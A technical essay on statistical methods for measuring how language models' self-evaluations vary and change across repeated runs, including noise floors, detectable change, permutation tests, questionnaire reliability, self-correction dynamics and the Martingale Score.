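Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, studied self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They wanted to count the maths problems that a model gained or lost the ability to solve. As a control, they tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, twice on the same 200 problems without self-training, taking one greedy answer per problem each time. On the second attempt, it solved six problems that it had failed before and failed nine that it had solved before. Without the control, these changes would have looked like the result of training that removed more abilities than it added.

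One answer is a poor estimate of whether a model can solve a problem. Xu and colleagues therefore sampled 128 answers per problem and recorded a change only when the share of correct answers clearly crossed one half (to at least 0.59 or below 0.41). On the same 200 problems, the untrained model now showed one loss and no gains. On a separate set of 1,163 problems near the edge of the model's ability, self-training led to 88 to 106 losses, compared with a noise floor of 8, so most of those losses were real.

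Each statistic has its own noise floor. In the untrained model, 18.9% of the 1,163 problems changed state when Xu and colleagues used single greedy answers, but only 0.8% did when they used 128 samples. Experimenters who study self-evaluations therefore need to measure separate noise floors for the mean rating, the share of "right" verdicts and the semantic entropy, by computing each one for several rounds in which nothing has changed.

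### First the same prompt, then other wordings

The experimenter first fixes everything that could affect the reply: the model version, the provider, any standing instructions, the temperature and top-p, the reply format, the length limit and, if the model is evaluating an answer, the text of that answer. The experimenter then sends the identical prompt many times, always in a fresh conversation, and records every reply, including those that contain no usable rating. Next, the experimenter repeats this with other versions of the prompt that ask for the same thing, for example by replacing "How confident are you that this answer is right?" with "How likely is it that this answer is correct?", or by listing the options in reverse order.

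Psychologists distinguish two kinds of reliability that correspond to these steps. Test-retest reliability is how closely results agree when the same test is repeated. Parallel-forms reliability is how closely results agree across different versions of a test meant to measure the same thing. People usually can't be retested until they have forgotten their first answers, but a model can be retested immediately in a new conversation, where it has no access to its earlier replies.

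Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured both kinds in current models, but for choices between gambles rather than self-evaluations. Each model chose between a 50% chance of 20 game tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15. They used 50 replies for each amount to estimate the sure amount that the model valued as highly as the gamble. The standard deviation of this estimate over repeated runs of one prompt was 0.31 game tokens for Claude Opus 5 and at most 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The paper's text describes Claude Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but its larger standard deviation means it was the least stable.

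Changing the form of the question had larger effects. Claude Opus 5's estimate changed by 0.95 when the order of the two options was reversed, and by 1.46 when all the sure amounts were presented together instead of in separate conversations. Rerunning a single prompt would not have revealed most of this variation. The other three models' estimates barely changed. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the stability of newer models to the way they tend to calculate the gamble's expected value (0.5 × 20 = 10) and choose accordingly. A model can't answer a question such as "How happy are you right now?" with that kind of calculation, so one that is stable on gambles may still vary considerably in its self-reports.

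### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

Replies can differ between runs even at temperature 0, because the probabilities vary slightly. At this setting the model uses greedy decoding, which means it always picks the most probable token, so a slight variation can change its choice. The probabilities vary because computers store numbers with limited digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because rounding removes each small term. Adding the two small terms first gives 1.01. Providers process users' requests in batches, and batch size can change the order of the additions. Some models also send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and other requests in the batch can affect which ones.

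These differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. If "7" has a probability of 0.401 and "8" has 0.400, a shift of 0.001 can reverse their order. The expected digit would hardly change, unless the model writes an explanation first, because a single reversed token can redirect the explanation and so change the rating.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often a model's verdict changes when it repeats the same comparison. Four models judged whether a candidate answer was better than, worse than or tied with a fixed reference answer. Each model judged every comparison ten times at temperature 0, with the model version and both answers held constant. The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that give different verdicts, or 1 minus the pairwise agreement. On 5,000 comparisons from the benchmark Arena-Hard, it was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6%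 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, it was 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some items can be very unstable even when the average disagreement is low. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, but on the others, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed. The noise largely averaged out over the whole benchmark, and Gemini's sets of the top one, three and five candidates were the same in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three, however, differed in at least half of the pairs of runs. These judges mostly assessed other models' answers, and all of them ran on Google's cloud platform, so the rates may differ for self-evaluations or other providers. Even so, the results show that an experimenter cannot apply one model's noise floor to another.

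Ayyagari did not test what caused the flips. Xu and colleagues tested one suspected cause, batching, by sending the same 200 problems either 64 at a time or one by one. Between two greedy passes, 16 results changed when the problems were sent 64 at a time, and 4 (2%) changed when they were sent one by one. Batching was therefore the main cause in their set-up. The provider may also have batched the single requests with other customers' requests, which an outside experimenter cannot prevent.

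In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) looked for sources of variation in longer reasoning by running each combination of model, task and reasoning strategy 30 times. The strategies ranged from asking for a direct answer to searching through many partial solutions. In the combinations they tested at several temperatures, scores varied about as much from run to run at temperature 0 as at 0.7. Clearer prompts and better extraction of the final answer raised the scores but did not reduce the variation, nor did more reasoning effort. On a number puzzle, the variation fell when they replaced the usual approximate scoring of partial solutions with an exact check, so errors in the approximate scores had evidently spread to the final result.

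Temperature still matters for one-digit ratings, whose spread comes mainly from sampling. Some strategies in *ReasonBENCH* add their own randomness, which would remain at temperature 0.

Potatmitis and colleagues also divided the variation in item scores among possible sources. About three quarters came from factors such as the task, the item and the system, about 1% came from differences between repeats, and about a quarter was unexplained. Reruns can matter more than the 1% suggests, because that figure only captures runs that are better or worse overall. If a model solves one question in the first run and a different one in the second, its total stays the same and the variation is counted as unexplained. This unexplained variation affects experimenters who track individual self-evaluations.

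Over longer periods, the provider may also replace the model behind an unchanged name. In Ayyagari's comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 scored the same answers from 1 to 10, and the older version gave 8.33 on average and the newer one 7.64. If a provider switched models like this under one name between two rounds, the model would seem to have changed its evaluation. The experimenter should request a dated version where one exists and log the version that the provider reports. Rerunning a fixed set of control questions in every round helps detect changes that the provider does not announce.

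Some providers can also make the noise floor look too low by storing replies and returning the stored copy when they receive the same prompt again. Ayyagari could not rule out that this happened occasionally, so he treats the measured flip rates as lower bounds. Adding a different short, meaningless string to each request would prevent this.

### The smallest detectable change

For numerical ratings, the standard error of measurement (SEM) is the standard deviation of repeated ratings of the same thing. Suppose ten reruns give a confidence of 0.80 three times, 0.85 three times, 0.90 three times and 0.95 once. The SEM is about 0.05. With several questions, the experimenter averages the variances within each question and takes the square root. This excludes differences between the questions, which are not noise.

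Two ratings both contain noise, so the variance of their difference is twice the variance of one rating, and its standard deviation is √2 × SEM. If the noise is roughly normally distributed, 95% of differences between unchanged ratings lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. The smallest detectable change (SDC) is therefore

SDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

With an SEM of 0.05, the SDC is 0.14. The rise from 0.80 to 0.90 at the start of this section is smaller than that, and a model that rates in steps of 0.05 would have to change its rating by three steps to exceed it. Averaging ten independent ratings in each round divides the SEM by √10, to 0.016, and lowers the SDC to 0.044.

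Averaging reruns does not remove the effect of the wording. Suppose reruns have a standard deviation of 0.05, as before, and switching between equivalent wordings adds a standard deviation of 0.04. The mean of ten reruns in one wording then has an SEM of √(0.05²/10 + 0.04²) = 0.043.

| Comparison | SEM of each value | SDC |
|---|---|---|
| One rating with another, same wording | 0.050 | 0.14 |
| Two means of ten ratings, same wording | 0.016 | 0.044 |
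| Two means of ten ratings, each round in a different wording | 0.043 | 0.12 |
| Two means of ten ratings, each rating in a new wording | 0.020 | 0.056 |

If both rounds use the same wording, its effect cancels, as long as that effect stays the same over time. Using a single wording is therefore the most sensitive way to detect change, but the result may hold only for that wording. Spreading the ten ratings over ten wordings reduces sensitivity only slightly and supports a more general claim.

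The same calculation works for other statistics if the noise is roughly normal. In the earlier example of ten judgements (6/3/1), the semantic entropy was 0.90 nats with a standard error of about 0.18, so two such rounds would have to differ by about 0.50 nats to show a change. With three possible verdicts, entropy cannot exceed 1.10 nats, so it could rise by at most 0.20, and rounds of ten are too small to show that such a model has become less certain.

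The threshold applies to one planned comparison. Among 100 unchanged questions, about five will exceed it by chance, which is one reason to use formal tests when comparing two rounds.

### How many reruns the noise floor needs

An SEM estimated from ten reruns is uncertain. If the noise is normally distributed, an estimate of 0.05 is compatible with a true SEM between 0.034 and 0.091, and so with an SDC between 0.10 and 0.25. Rerunning each of twenty questions ten times narrows the SEM's range to 0.045–0.056, if the questions are about equally noisy. If all ten reruns give 0.95, the estimated SEM is 0, but the model may still occasionally give other ratings.

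Xu and colleagues show how a single measurement of the noise floor can mislead. They examined a statistic that counts a problem as newly reachable if the model solved it in none of 128 attempts before training and in at least one afterwards. When they compared the untrained model with itself, 7 of 25 hard competition problems counted as newly reachable. The model had solved each of the seven in exactly one attempt, so requiring two correct attempts seemed to reduce the noise floor to zero. However, the study contained eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model, and across the 110 ordered comparisons between them, the stricter rule still produced false gains in 5.8% of cases on average and 13.6% in the worst comparison. Studies that test several training methods often already have such repeated baselines, so they may be able to estimate the noise floor better without new experiments.

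Labels based on a cut-off need especially many samples. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) examined lists of maths problems labelled hard because a model solved them in at most 10% of attempts. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of problems on both divided by the number on at least one. With 32 attempts per problem, the overlap was 0.75 between separately trained models and only 0.80 between two tests of the same model. Retesting the same model therefore reproduced about 81% of the disagreement that one might have attributed to training. With 8 to 16 attempts, the overlap was between 0.63 and 0.73, and they project that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem.

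Most of the disagreement involved problems close to the cut-off, where a few lucky answers change the label. The same would happen if an experimenter called a model "sure" whenever at least 90% of its verdicts were "right". Comparing the shares of "right" verdicts directly avoids this problem.

### Do questionnaires measure anything stable in models?

Researchers often give models personality and attitude questionnaires that psychologists designed for people. They disagree about whether the scores measure anything stable, partly because they have tested different kinds of reliability.

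In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model gives the same answer when the same item appears in a different form, which is closest to parallel-forms reliability. They asked 17 models 693 yes-or-no questions from 39 questionnaires at temperature 0. When they added a space after the prompt's final colon, the small model Falcon-7B went from always giving a valid answer to never giving one. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon left only 33% of Llama 2 7B Chat's answers unchanged, compared with 88% for GPT-4.

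The hardest test reversed the meaning of each statement, so a consistent model should switch its answer between "yes" and "no". Ten of the 15 models in this test switched about as often as random answers would, or less often. Only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored at least 0.6 on all the consistency tests, a threshold that Shu and colleagues chose by inspecting the results.

Shu and colleagues contrast their work with a 2023 study by Serapio-García and colleagues, which they say found reliable and valid personality traits in models. That study measured internal consistency, or how well answers to different questionnaire items agree. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha, which rises when respondents who agree with one item on a scale also tend to agree with the others.

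Both results can be true of the same models. Suppose a scale for extraversion contains "I enjoy parties", "I talk to strangers" and "I like crowds", and some models agree with almost any statement while others rarely do. Answers to the three items would correlate strongly, so internal consistency would be high. Reversed items would reveal the problem, because the models that agree with almost anything would also agree with "I avoid parties". BLOOMZ-1B1, one of the small models in Shu and colleagues' study, behaved much like this. It kept its answers when the options changed from yes and no to true and false, but it also tended to keep them when the statement was reversed. Internal consistency is therefore weak evidence of a stable trait unless the questionnaire includes reversed items.

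The models in that study date from 2023 or earlier, and most had 13 billion parameters or fewer. Since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were among the few that passed, the study is weak evidence about how current models would do. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from 50 models and 45 questionnaires, with items presented one at a time at temperature 1.0. Three items happened to appear twice with identical prompts, which allowed a small check of test-retest reliability. Of the 139 pairs of valid answers, 70.5% matched exactly, and the correlation was 0.55. The items had only four options, so some of the matches were probably due to chance.

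Another 35 items appeared in more than one questionnaire with the same wording and scale, but the instructions around them could differ, so comparing the answers is partly a retest and partly a mild parallel-forms test. For each model, Plisiecki and colleagues averaged the 35 answers from each set of appearances. These averages correlated at 0.915 across the 50 models.

The two figures are compatible because averaging cancels much of the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychometrics, gives the reliability of an average of k comparable items as kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one item. With 35 items, an r of 0.235 gives the average a reliability of 0.915. A high correlation between averages therefore does not show that any single answer is repeatable.

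The correlations also give a rough SDC, because the SEM equals the standard deviation between models times √(1 − reliability). The SDC is about 1.9 times the standard deviation between models for a single answer with a reliability of 0.55, and about 0.8 times for the 35-item average. One changed answer on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a model's self-report has changed, but a shift in a long average can be meaningful. An experimenter who is interested in change also has to compare the means, because the correlation would still be 1 if every model scored one point higher the second time.

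On this evidence, current models give repeatable questionnaire averages, at least when the wording of the items stays the same. But averages can be reliable without being valid, that is, without measuring what their names suggest, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read three kilograms too high.

Plisiecki and colleagues found good reason to doubt that the scores measure the intended human traits. A single dimension explained 47.1% of the variance in the models' scores across all 45 questionnaires. The absolute correlation with this dimension was 0.946 for scores on an empathy questionnaire, 0.930 for one on difficulties in regulating emotions, and 0.913 for one on the need for clear-cut answers. Questionnaires that measured separate traits should not all correlate so strongly with one dimension.

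Three psychology students rated 300 items, without seeing the models' answers, to help identify what the dimension represents. Models high on the dimension tended to agree more with statements about inner experience and less with statements that make the respondent look good. All the ratings together explained only 22.1% of the differences between items, so this interpretation is partial. Another test asked the models to answer as a typical person would. The variance between models fell by about 61%, and the items with the largest drops included those about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score that gave more weight to items with larger drops correlated at 0.864 with the dimension. A model's empathy score may therefore be stable from one run to the next and still largely reflect how readily the model attributes experiences to itself.

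## Measuring change from one round to the next

Once experimenters know how much an unchanged model's self-evaluations vary, they can compare two rounds. In the running example, the first round produced six judgements of "right", three of "unsure" and one of "wrong". Suppose they then add an encyclopaedia passage to the prompt and collect ten more judgements, again in fresh conversations. Nine are "right" and one is "unsure". The share of "right" has risen from 60% to 90%, and the entropy has fallen from 0.90 to 0.33 nats. But with only ten judgements per round, an unchanged model could easily produce both results.

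### Ratings and verdicts

For numerical ratings, the simplest measure of change is the mean of the second round minus the mean of the first. If both rounds cover the same questions, the experimenter should subtract question by question and then average, so that differences between the questions don't add to the noise.

The mean difference misses changes that cancel. If confidence rises by 0.2 on half of the questions and falls by 0.2 on the other half, the mean difference is 0, while the mean absolute difference is 0.2. However, noise makes the mean absolute difference positive even when nothing has changed. With normal noise and the SEM of 0.05 from the earlier example, two single ratings of the same answer differ by 0.056 on average, so only the excess over 0.056 is evidence of change.

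The usual measure of change in verdicts is the flip rate between rounds. Suppose a model judges 100 of its answers twice and 18 verdicts flip. The flip rate is 18% whether 14 verdicts go from "wrong" to "right" and 4 the other way, or 9 go each way. Only the first pattern suggests that the model now judges its answers more favourably. McNemar's test compares the number of flips in each direction. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur with a probability of 0.03. Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model twice and found six gains and nine losses. The corresponding probability is 0.61, so the test would not have indicated a shift in either direction.

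With several verdicts per question, the experimenter can pair every verdict from the first round with every verdict from the second. In the running example, 43 of the 100 pairs differ. Verdicts also differ within each round, in 60% of pairs in the first and 20% in the second, or 40% on average. Disagreement between the rounds is therefore only 3 percentage points higher than the average disagreement within them. Comparing only the most common verdict would show no flip, since it is "right" both times.

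### Distributions over meanings

The drop in entropy, 0.57 nats in the example, measures how much more settled the judgements have become, but not which meanings gained or lost. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the two distributions meaning by meaning. If P and Q are the distributions and M is their average, then

JSD = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

In the example, M is 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, with an entropy of 0.687 nats. The two rounds have a mean entropy of 0.612 nats, so the divergence is 0.076 nats. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for distributions that have no meanings in common. If nine "right" and one "unsure" became one "right" and nine "unsure", the divergence would be 0.37 nats, although the entropy would not change. The better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It would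 be infinite in the example because "wrong" has a probability of 0.1 in the first round and 0 in the second.

The divergence only makes sense if both rounds use the same groups. For free text, the experimenter should pool the replies from both rounds before grouping them by meaning. Otherwise "right" in one round and "correct" in the other may count as different meanings. Like entropy, the divergence treats all meanings as equally far apart. If the order of the verdicts matters, the experimenter can score them 0, 0.5 and 1 and compare the mean scores, which rise from 0.75 to 0.95 in the example.

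### Testing the difference

A likelihood-ratio test asks how much better two separate distributions fit the data than a single shared one. For two rounds of equal size with N judgements in total, its statistic is

G = 2N × JSD

With N = 20, G is 3.04. If the model hasn't changed, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of meanings minus one, which is two here. With two degrees of freedom, the p-value, the chance that an unchanged model would produce a G at least this large, is e^(−G/2), or 0.22.

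With fifty judgements per round in the same proportions (30/15/5 and 45/5/0), the divergence is the same, but G rises to 15.2 and p falls to about 0.0005. The divergence measures the size of the change, while the p-value also depends on the number of judgements, so a report should give both. By the usual approximation, an experimenter needs about 32 judgements per round for an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size at the 5% level.

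At ten judgements per round, the chi-squared distribution is itself a rough approximation. It works well when each meaning should occur at least about five times in each round, and "wrong" occurs once in both rounds together. A permutation test avoids the approximation and is the better choice for small counts. It works as follows:

1. Compute the chosen measure of change for the two real rounds.
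2. Pool all the judgements and deal them at random into two new rounds of the original sizes.
3. Compute the measure again, and repeat the shuffle several thousand times.
4. Take the share of shuffles with a change at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

In the example, the twenty judgements can be split into two rounds of ten in 184,756 ways, few enough to calculate p exactly. The divergence is at least 0.076 in 30% of the splits, so p is 0.30 rather than 0.22. The average divergence over all the splits is 0.066, because the JSD can never be negative and sampling noise therefore pushes it up. The observed 0.076 is barely more than chance would produce.

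The permutation test also works with other measures, and for the drop in entropy it gives a p-value of 0.25. The drop of 0.57 nats would have counted as a real change under the earlier estimate, which required two rounds like these to differ by about 0.50 nats. But that estimate assumes normally distributed noise, which is a poor assumption for the entropy of ten judgements. The experimenter should choose the measure before seeing the data, since trying five and reporting the smallest p-value would produce more false alarms.

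An approximate 95% interval for the rise in the share of "right" runs from −0.06 to 0.66, so the data are compatible with no change and with a very large one. A p-value of 0.30 is therefore not evidence that the model stayed the same.

If there are several questions, the experimenter should shuffle only within each question, and within each wording if a question has more than one. The test also requires judgements from fresh conversations. If the experimenter tests many questions separately, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits false alarms. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × i/m, where i is its rank and m is the number of tests. It counts that result and all those before it as changes. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the changes it reports are false.

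### Changes in free text

For longer texts, the experimenter can compute a distance between every pair of replies, then compare the average for pairs from different rounds with the average for pairs from the same round. Repeating this comparison many times, with whole replies randomly shuffled between rounds each time, gives a p-value.

Embedding distance takes little compute, but it can rise when only the wording changes. If a provider's update makes the model chattier, the distance between rounds will rise even though the replies make the same claims. It can also miss a reversal, such as from "I have feelings" to "I have no feelings", a weakness already apparent in de Lima Prestes's study.

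The share of pairs that an entailment model judges contradictory is therefore a better measure of whether the second round conflicts with the first, but it misses changes of degree. "Probably right" and "certainly right" do not contradict each other, so a model could become much more confident without affecting the score. Splitting self-descriptions into claims partly solves this problem. If five of ten replies deny having feelings in the first round and nine of ten do so in the second, the experimenter can test that difference like any other change in verdicts.

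| Measure | From 6/3/1 to 9/1/0 | Permutation p | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (verdicts scored 0, 0.5, 1) | +0.20 | 0.25 | Changes that cancel; changes in spread |
| Flip rate between rounds, minus the rate within rounds | 0.43 − 0.40 = 0.03 | 0.30 | Direction |
| Change in entropy | −0.57 nats | 0.25 | Which meanings gained or lost |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.076 nats | 0.30 | How far apart the meanings are |
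| Contradictory pairs between rounds | 9% | 0.25 | Changes of degree or emphasis |
| Embedding distance | Requires the texts | Requires the texts | Negation; also registers mere rewording |

### When the model can see its earlier answer

The judgements in the running example came from fresh conversations. If the second prompt includes the model's first answer, that answer can affect whether the model changes its mind. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, mainly using Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The model chose between two latitudes for a city. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the two option letters, so no confidence rating appeared in the conversation.

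A second prompt then let the model change its answer. This prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice from a fictitious second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blanked out. Kumaran and colleagues ran 2,000 questions through all 36 combinations of these conditions at temperature 1.0.

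Overall, the model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. The comparison is cleanest without advice, where the model never changed a visible answer but changed a hidden one in up to about 12.5% of cases. (The three types of advice were equally common, and opposing advice led to changes in 85.0% of cases when the answer was hidden, which leaves at most 12.5% for the condition without advice.) Kumaran and colleagues use the condition without advice as their baseline, since changes there can only come from sampling and small differences between the prompts. Showing the model its answer removed this noise, so an experimenter who ran only the visible condition might mistake the lack of changes for certainty.

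Showing the model its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer, by 0.21 in a regression across all conditions, although the answer gave it no new information about the city. Without advice, the model's average confidence was 0.21 above that of an ideal Bayesian observer when the answer was visible, and within 0.001 of it when the answer was hidden.

Simple copying doesn't explain the effect. In another experiment, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the prompt sometimes displayed a wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed this answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the prompt displayed its real answer. The effect did depend on whose answer the model was shown. When the prompt in the latitude experiment attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, the model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3%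 when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model tends to stay consistent with its own choices. They found the same bias in GPT-4o and o1-preview. A later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), extends the argument to the confidence that models state in words.

When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes's rule prescribes, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far. The advice was presented as coming from another model, so pushback from a user may have a different effect.

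These results are a good reason to hide the first answer from the model in the second round, unless its influence is part of what the experimenter wants to measure. In that case, a control that attributes the same answer to another source can separate the effect of being told the answer is its own from the effect of seeing an answer at all.

### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

In self-correction, the model is supposed to use its earlier answer. The change in accuracy then combines two kinds of flip, from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe the process with two probabilities. "Keep" is the chance that a right answer is still right after the next round, and "fix" is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. The right answers after a round are those that the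 model kept plus those that it fixed:

new accuracy = keep × old accuracy + fix × (1 − old accuracy)

With keep at 0.9 and fix at 0.2, a model that starts with 50 right answers out of 100 keeps 45 of them and fixes 10 of the wrong ones, so its accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.55. If it starts with 80 right answers, it keeps 72 and fixes 4, so its accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.76. Self-correction can therefore look helpful on a hard test and harmful on an easy one, even when keep and fix are the same on both.

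Accuracy stops changing when the old and new values are equal. Solving for that value gives

limit = fix / (1 − keep + fix)

which is 0.2/0.3 = 0.667 in the example. Subtracting the limit from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance from the limit by keep − fix, here 0.7. After t rounds,

accuracy = limit + (keep − fix)^t × (starting accuracy − limit)

| Round | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.8 |
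|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 0.585 | 0.732 |
| 5 | 0.639 | 0.689 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Even after accuracy reaches its limit, individual answers keep changing. In each round, 6.7% of all answers go from right to wrong and another 6.7% go from wrong to right, so the flip rate is 13.3% but accuracy stays the same. An experimenter who compares only the accuracy of two rounds would miss these changes.

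The derivation assumes that the prompt contains the model's last answer but no earlier ones, so the chances of keeping and fixing an answer to a given question can stay the same in every round. If the prompt contains the whole conversation, a model that has given the same answer three times may be less likely to change it than one that has given it once.

For a whole set of questions, Yang and colleagues also assume that the average keep and fix rates stay constant. This is a stronger assumption, because the easily fixed errors disappear first. Suppose a model starts with only wrong answers and never spoils a right one. On half of the questions its chance of fixing an error is 0.4, and on the other half it is 0. The average fix rate is 0.2 in the first round but 0.15 in the second, because most of the remaining errors are on questions where the model can't fix them. With a constant rate of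 0.2, the formula predicts that accuracy will approach 100%, while the true limit is 50%. In Tran's experiment, repeated requests fixed almost none of the errors that had survived the first one. This suggests that such errors are common, although the model in that experiment could see the whole conversation.

Yang and colleagues estimated the keep and fix rates from a single round of self-correction, then compared the predicted accuracy with the measured accuracy over five rounds. They used eight models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo, and eight datasets covering mathematics, code and general knowledge, but did not test every model on every dataset. In their plots, the predicted curves follow the measured ones closely, and accuracy approaches the predicted limit without exceeding it. They report no numerical measure of the error, so it is hard to tell how well their method would compare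 with a simpler one, such as fitting a curve to the first two rounds.

They also set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B to values from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy always converged to the same value. This supports the idea that final accuracy doesn't depend on starting accuracy. It is weaker support for constant average rates, because each question could converge to its own limit even if the rates differed between questions. The two rates they measured for Llama 3 8B stayed nearly constant from round to round, which is more direct evidence for constant rates.

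The wording of the request changes the keep and fix rates. Yang and colleagues mostly asked the question again. When they added "Are you sure?", Llama 3 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell in every round towards a lower limit. In the example, if a more sceptical prompt reduced keep from 0.9 to 0.7 and left fix at 0.2, the limit would fall from 0.667 to 0.4. By contrast, Gemma 3 kept every answer, right or wrong, in the visible condition without advice, so keep was 1, fix was 0 and accuracy could not change.

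The keep and fix rates do not by themselves show that a model is evaluating its answers. Suppose a model ignores its earlier answer and solves every question afresh, with a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. Its keep rate would be 0.82 and its fix rate 0.18, because right answers tend to come from easy questions and wrong ones from hard questions. Its accuracy would stay at 50%. To find out what the feedback adds, the experimenter should measure both rates again in fresh conversations, without the earlier answer, and compare the results.

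### Does the first rating predict the change?

The two-state model needs an answer key. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of the same name that needs only two ratings per question. It relies on a property of rational belief: new evidence can move the belief a long way, but nobody should be able to predict the direction from the current belief. A forecaster who expects to be more confident tomorrow already has a reason to be more confident today. The name comes from probability theory, where a martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value.

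To test for this, He and colleagues fit a straight line across many questions:

second rating − first rating = β₀ + M × first rating + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. A rational reasoner has a slope of 0. A positive slope means high ratings tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. For example, if M = 0.1, the gap between an answer first rated 0.8 and one first rated 0.2 tends to grow by 0.06. A negative slope means ratings tend to move back towards the middle.

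He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, in three domains. The models forecast events from Metaculus and Polymarket, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and used abstracts and reviews to decide whether a machine-learning conference should accept papers. They either reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of themselves. They did this with a system prompt to defend their first view, a system prompt to question it, or no system prompt.

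With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The averages per reasoning step were 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions. Scores were less consistent with debate. In debates about forecasts, 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. The prompts made little difference overall. The average was 0.082 when the prompt told the model to argue only for its existing belief, 0.072 when it told the model to be critical, and 0.075 without a prompt. If the score measures entrenchment, telling the model to argue only for its existing belief should have a larger effect.

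He and colleagues also compared the size of the Martingale Score with the Brier score of the final probabilities. Among the forecasting set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, those with a Martingale Score near 0 had Brier scores slightly better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast, while those near 0.04 did worse than 0.25. This correlation between set-ups doesn't show that entrenchment caused the errors, although He and colleagues describe it as causal. They claim in a figure caption that the relationship holds in every set-up, but acknowledge in the limitations section that they did not demonstrate it for paper reviews.

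The ratings came from a judge, usually GPT-4o, which read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step. Its instructions were to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score may partly measure how one-sided reasoning affects a reader rather than how the reasoning model's confidence changes. An experimenter could avoid this by asking the reasoning model to rate its own answer in a side branch.

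The martingale property applies only to beliefs about something that stays fixed, such as whether an answer is right. A model's happiness rating could fall predictably over a sad conversation without the model being irrational. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses the martingale property to measure the uncertainty of a model that keeps reading its own earlier answers. If the model's answer probabilities form a martingale, they settle on a limit, and the spread of possible limits can serve as the measure of uncertainty.

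### Noise in the first rating

Noise alone can produce a negative Martingale Score. Suppose the model's true confidence doesn't change between rounds, but each rating contains random noise. If the first rating happens to be too high, the second will usually be lower. If the first happens to be too low, the second will usually be higher. This is regression to the mean. In the regression, the noise in the first rating appears on both sides of the equation, with a plus sign in the first rating and a minus sign in the change. The expected slope is

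M = −σ² / (V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the true ratings across questions and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the noise has one of 0.10, then M = −0.01/(0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2. This is about twice the average score for contested opinions, with the opposite sign. Noise in the second rating makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

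This effect can hide real entrenchment. If the true slope is 0.1, the expected score with the same amount of noise is (0.1 × 0.04 − 0.01)/0.05 = −0.12, so a model that becomes entrenched would seem to overreact.

He et al. checked that other judges agreed with GPT-4o, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88, but did not examine how disagreement between judges would bias the slope. A correlation of 0.75 would mean that about a quarter of the variance in the ratings is noise, if the judges are equally noisy. If that noise were independent from one step to the next, it would lower the slope by about 0.25. Such noise could not produce their positive scores, so the entrenchment could be stronger than they report.

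The noise is probably not independent, though, because the judge rated all the steps of an argument in one reply. An error that affects every step equally cancels out of the change and only shrinks the slope towards zero. A judge that starts near 50% and gives more extreme ratings as it reads more text could even create a positive slope. Without repeated ratings of the same text, we can't tell which effect dominated.

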